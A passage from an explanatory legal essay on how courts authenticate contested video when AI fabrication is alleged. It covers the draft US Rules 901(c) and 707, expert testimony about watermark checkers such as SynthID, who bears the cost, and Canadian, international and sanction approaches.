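The federal committee has drafted a rule for these disputes but hasn't adopted it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the working text of Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, "in whole or in part", must "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication".
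2. If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if the side offering it shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

The first step would end a dispute like the one in *Huang*, where Tesla offered only a general possibility that the recording was fake. The second would replace the mild standard with the one in Rule 104(a), which could keep the family's video out. Suppose the judge was 90 percent sure that the video was genuine, and the checker's result reduced her confidence to 47 percent, as it did for the viewer in the earlier invented example. She could still admit the video under the present rule, but under Rule 901(c) she would have to exclude it unless the family added more evidence. Suppose the family then offered a second witness's matching video, which was twenty times as likely to exist if the first video was genuine as if it was fake. Her odds that the first was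 genuine would rise from 0.9:1 to 18:1, or about 95 percent.

The bystander's testimony might not be enough at the second step. According to the draft note, a witness with knowledge "will not ordinarily" meet the higher standard, because the witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That is a good reason to be careful with someone who recognises a voice, as in *Burnley*, but a weaker objection to a woman who filmed the shooting from the pavement and still has the phone. To doubt her, the judge would have to think that she is lying or that someone altered the file without her noticing.

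The draft doesn't specify whether a positive checker result would satisfy the first step. In September 2026 Capra proposed adding a list of facts that could help a challenger. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight of them, including missing or odd metadata, unexplained compression artefacts, the lack of an original file, gaps in custody and evidence that the party offering the item is known to have used generative AI tools. A watermark result isn't among them, though it could be evidence that someone used an AI tool. Several of the facts would also be true of almost any genuine video shared on social media. The family could avoid most of them by offering the file from the phone.

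The word "fabricated" may cause more trouble, because the draft defines generative AI but not fabrication. If the reporter's noise reduction used generative AI, the officer's lawyer could argue that AI had fabricated the clip "in part". The family would answer that removing grain fabricates nothing, and the judge would have to choose between those readings.

The committee has hesitated largely because so few judges report the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed the country's federal trial judges. Brinsa reports that 931 judges, or 45 percent, responded. Only 15 of them, or 1.6 percent, had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it once. Judges couldn't report fakes that nobody questioned. One response described a federal case in Texas in which an informant's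 fabricated audiovisual material had led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The survey didn't cover state courts, which handle most family disputes and prosecutions.

Judges also described what they would want from a challenger. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 13 percent of the comments described a direct challenge, such as a visible glitch, and 8 percent an indirect one, such as proof that the person had never been to the place shown. It concludes that federal judges already largely agree with the draft's first step. *Martinez* suggests that some do not, since the defendant in that case could take an unsupported claim to the jury.

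On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from technical experts in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the purpose of the event was to decide whether the drafts are needed at all. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she doesn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. According to Brinsa, she added that watermarking would improve but never become completely reliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) mentioned both her warning and the small number of reported cases. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. For now, the family's case would proceed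 under Rule 901(a).

### Getting the checker's result before the jury

The officer's lawyer also has to authenticate the checker's result. Anyone could fake a screenshot of the checker's page, so someone has to testify about who ran the check, when, with which tool and on which copy of the video. The lawyer should record the hash of the checked file, because otherwise the family can argue that the check was run on a different file.

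Rule 702 governs the reliability of expert testimony, including testimony that a file contains SynthID's watermark. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have considered whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it and its acceptance among specialists. Some states, including Washington, rely mainly on acceptance, and the judge in *Puloka* rejected AI software on that ground even though an expert vouched for it.

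The lawyer might try to avoid Rule 702 by having a paralegal testify about running the system. Furman acknowledges that the rule doesn't clearly cover a lay witness who operates a system without understanding it. Proposed Rule 707 would cover such testimony by applying Rule 702's requirements to the AI output itself, and the revised draft would "ordinarily" require an expert. In May 2026 the committee took no action on the proposal and put it on the same autumn agenda as Rule 901(c). Some commentators saw no current problem for the rule to fix, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI output is already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

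A certificate under Rule 902(13) wouldn't solve the problem either. If Google certified that its system had produced the result, that would establish where the result came from but, as the draft note to Rule 707 points out, not that it is right. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but that showing only has to meet the mild standard. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish the provision. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026.

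Although Rule 707 isn't in force, its draft note is a useful list of questions for any judge who has to assess a checker:

| What the draft note asks | What is known about Google's checker |
|---|---|
| Has anyone validated the process in circumstances like this case? | Google's researchers published tests on still images, using a variant for partners. They did not test dark phone video that several platforms had compressed. |
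| Is the error rate low? | Google doesn't appear to have published a false-positive rate for everyday use. |
| Can someone reproduce or audit the output? | Google changed its tools after two reported errors, so an old result may not recur. |
| Have independent evaluators had access? | The public can submit files but can't inspect the decoder. |
| Does the other side know how it works? | Google has described the general design but keeps the decoder private. |

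The officer's lawyer would probably need a witness from Google to fill these gaps. That witness could run the internal decoder on the exact file, report the score and threshold, and perhaps read the hidden message in the mark. Such testimony would be much stronger evidence than a one-line result from a web page. It could also help the family, because Google's logs or fingerprints might show that its generator never produced such a video.

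Google would have reason to resist disclosing how its decoder works, since the details would help forgers. Courts have faced this conflict with other closed software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to give the defence access to the source code of its DNA-analysis program, under restrictions to protect the company's secrets. A judge could make a similar order for a watermark checker, or exclude the result if Google refused. The draft note to Rule 707 lists access through research licences among the factors for a judge to consider, but an expert could not measure a very low error rate in a few hours with a decoder.

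Even with a well-validated checker, an expert could reliably testify only that the mark is present, not that the officer didn't shoot, because the checker would also detect a forged mark or one left by a harmless edit. A careful judge might therefore let the expert testify about the watermark but forbid the words "AI-generated". She might also warn the jury that machines make mistakes, as the draft note suggests. If the expert couldn't connect the mark to any change in what the video shows, she could exclude the result under Rule 403, which lets judges keep out evidence when its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

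An AI classifier would be harder to use in court, because published error rates on real video vary so widely. An article that Capra reproduces in his memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules warns that detection tools are largely untried in court and that their results can vary as the underlying models change. It recommends older methods, such as examining a file's metadata and binary structure, because experts can repeat them.

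The opposite problem arises when a prosecutor has to prove that a recording is AI-made. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, attributes the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content came from AI. Jurors don't usually explain their verdicts, though, and these jurors may have had other doubts. A prosecutor must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than the officer's lawyer would face in a civil suit.

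### The family's answer, and who pays for it

The family's best option is to have an expert examine the phone. If the original has no detectable mark and shows the same events as the marked copy, the family can offer the original alone, and it hardly matters how the copy came to be marked. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is normally as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity, so the officer would have an argument against a marked duplicate that isn't available against the phone's own file.

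The reporter could testify about the noise reduction or produce the editing software's records. Other people's footage, the officer's body camera, the emergency call and the medical evidence could confirm the sequence of events. A real bullet at the angle the video shows would be hard to explain if AI had generated the shooting. The family can also ask the officer, who was there, to say under oath which part of the video is false. If he can't name one, jurors may conclude that the video is genuine.

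The family would have a harder time if the phone was lost or the checker also flagged the original. They would then need an expert to consider whether the phone's own software had made an AI edit, and perhaps a court order for Google's records. A record the camera signed when she filmed would help, but few witnesses have one.

All this costs money. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays for its own experts, so a screenshot from a free public checker could force the family to hire one. In *The End of Reality?* (2025), from the National Association for Presiding Judges and Court Executive Officers (NAPCO), the law professor Rebecca Delfino calls this an "access-to-justice issue". *DeMissie* shows how much work even a weak accusation can cause, although in that case a casino and a police department had to answer it.

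Rule 901(c) would protect the family from bare accusations, but once a judge accepted a checker result as sufficient, the family would bear the heavier burden and most of the cost. Delfino (2025) presents her own version of the rule as an attempt to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants. She also doubts that witnesses and metadata are enough to expose AI manipulation, a view that makes expert evidence harder to avoid.

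Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint a neutral expert and, in a civil case like this one, to divide the fee between the parties. In a criminal trial, a defendant who can't afford an expert can ask the court to pay for one. A judge could also require the officer's side to show that the checker is reliable before the family has to spend anything. That order seems fairest, since the officer's side chose to rely on the checker.

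### Canada

Canadian law also starts with a low threshold. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. In 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council issued non-binding guidance on applying existing law to AI. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance warns judges about fakes that pass as genuine and about genuine evidence that someone challenges as fake, which it calls the "deepfake defence". It advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence when someone claims fakery, rather than accept the claim merely because the technology exists or dismiss it.

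In *R. v. Medow* (2025), a judge of the Ontario Court of Justice did much the same. The judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. That court sits without juries, so the same judge decides whether to admit evidence and how much weight to give it. The distinction between Rules 104(a) and 104(b) therefore matters less there than in an American jury trial, where it is very important.

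Ontario may act before the American committee in civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules for both deepfakes and evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, with the text due in November. Lawyers who spoke to Mach (2026) for *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* expect more fakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

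### International criminal cases

War crimes prosecutors often depend on recordings made by people they will never meet. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relying heavily on videos of executions posted on social media. He died in 2021, before any trial at which his lawyers could have contested the videos.

The court has no jury and no direct equivalent of Rule 901. Its judges consider an item's relevance, its value as evidence and any unfairness it might cause, and often resolve doubts about authenticity only when they weigh all the evidence at the end. A positive watermark result would be one more fact for them to weigh. This flexibility helps when the person who made the recording is dead or in hiding, but it means the prosecution may not learn until the judgment whether its verification was good enough.

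The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the University of California, Berkeley's Human Rights Center and the UN human rights office released in 2020, gives investigators a common method. An investigator who finds the bystander's video online should save the file, its web address, the surrounding page and any metadata, record when and how they collected it, and compute a hash. To verify the video, the investigator examines its source, technical properties and content, including the location and what the people in it are doing. The Protocol is guidance, so judges can admit evidence from investigators who didn't follow it.

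Early preservation is also a good defence against a forged watermark, although the Protocol predates public watermark checkers. Suppose an archive saved the video an hour after the bystander posted it, and a marked version appeared two days later. Investigators could still compare the two versions years later, even if the bystander had lost her phone and the platform had deleted her post, and the hash would show that nobody had altered the archived copy in the meantime.

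Jurors' reactions to contested recordings concern national courts more than international ones. The TRUE project at Swansea University, led by Yvonne McDermott Rees, studies whether deepfakes are eroding trust in recordings of human rights violations, partly through mock juries. Mock jurors hear evidence about a recording and then discuss it together, so they resemble a real jury more closely than people who answer a survey alone, although they know that nobody's liberty depends on their verdict.

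### Penalties for forged marks and baseless claims

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, explicitly forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels they require on AI-generated content, or to supply tools or services for doing so. They also forbid using improper labels to harm other people's lawful rights and interests, which seems to cover putting a false AI mark on a genuine recording. The rules leave penalties to other laws. It is unclear whether a watermark copied from a foreign company would count as a required label, though the ban on harmful labelling might still apply.

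The European Union's marking duty applies to companies that provide AI systems, not to a person who forges a mark on somebody else's photograph. Elsewhere, a victim would usually have to rely on general law. In the United States, altering a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Texas informant whose fabricated material led to an indictment was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Somebody who stamped a watermark on the bystander's video only to win an argument online would probably not be guilty of obstruction. The bystander might sue for defamation if the forger accused her of faking the video, but she would first have to identify the forger.

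Judges have more ways to deal with the lawyers and litigants before them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that evidence supports, or is likely to support, its factual claims, and the court can impose penalties if that isn't true. Rule 37 addresses the tactic Tesla tried. If a party unreasonably refuses to admit that a recording is genuine and the other side later proves it, the court can make the refusing party pay the cost of proving it, including lawyers' fees. This may be the most useful sanction for a family that has had to hire a video expert.

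A party can also lose a verdict by making baseless arguments to the jury. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which defence lawyers told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The judge set aside the defence's verdict. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Criminal defendants have more leeway than civil parties because they may require the prosecution to prove its case, but their lawyers still can't invent facts.

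These sanctions work poorly against a forged watermark. The officer's lawyer may not know the mark is forged, and a positive result from a well-known checker gives him an honest basis for questioning the video. Rule 11 wouldn't apply to him unless he kept pressing the claim after the evidence had plainly refuted it. The family could prove the video genuine and win the case, but still be unable to recover the expert's fee from anyone.
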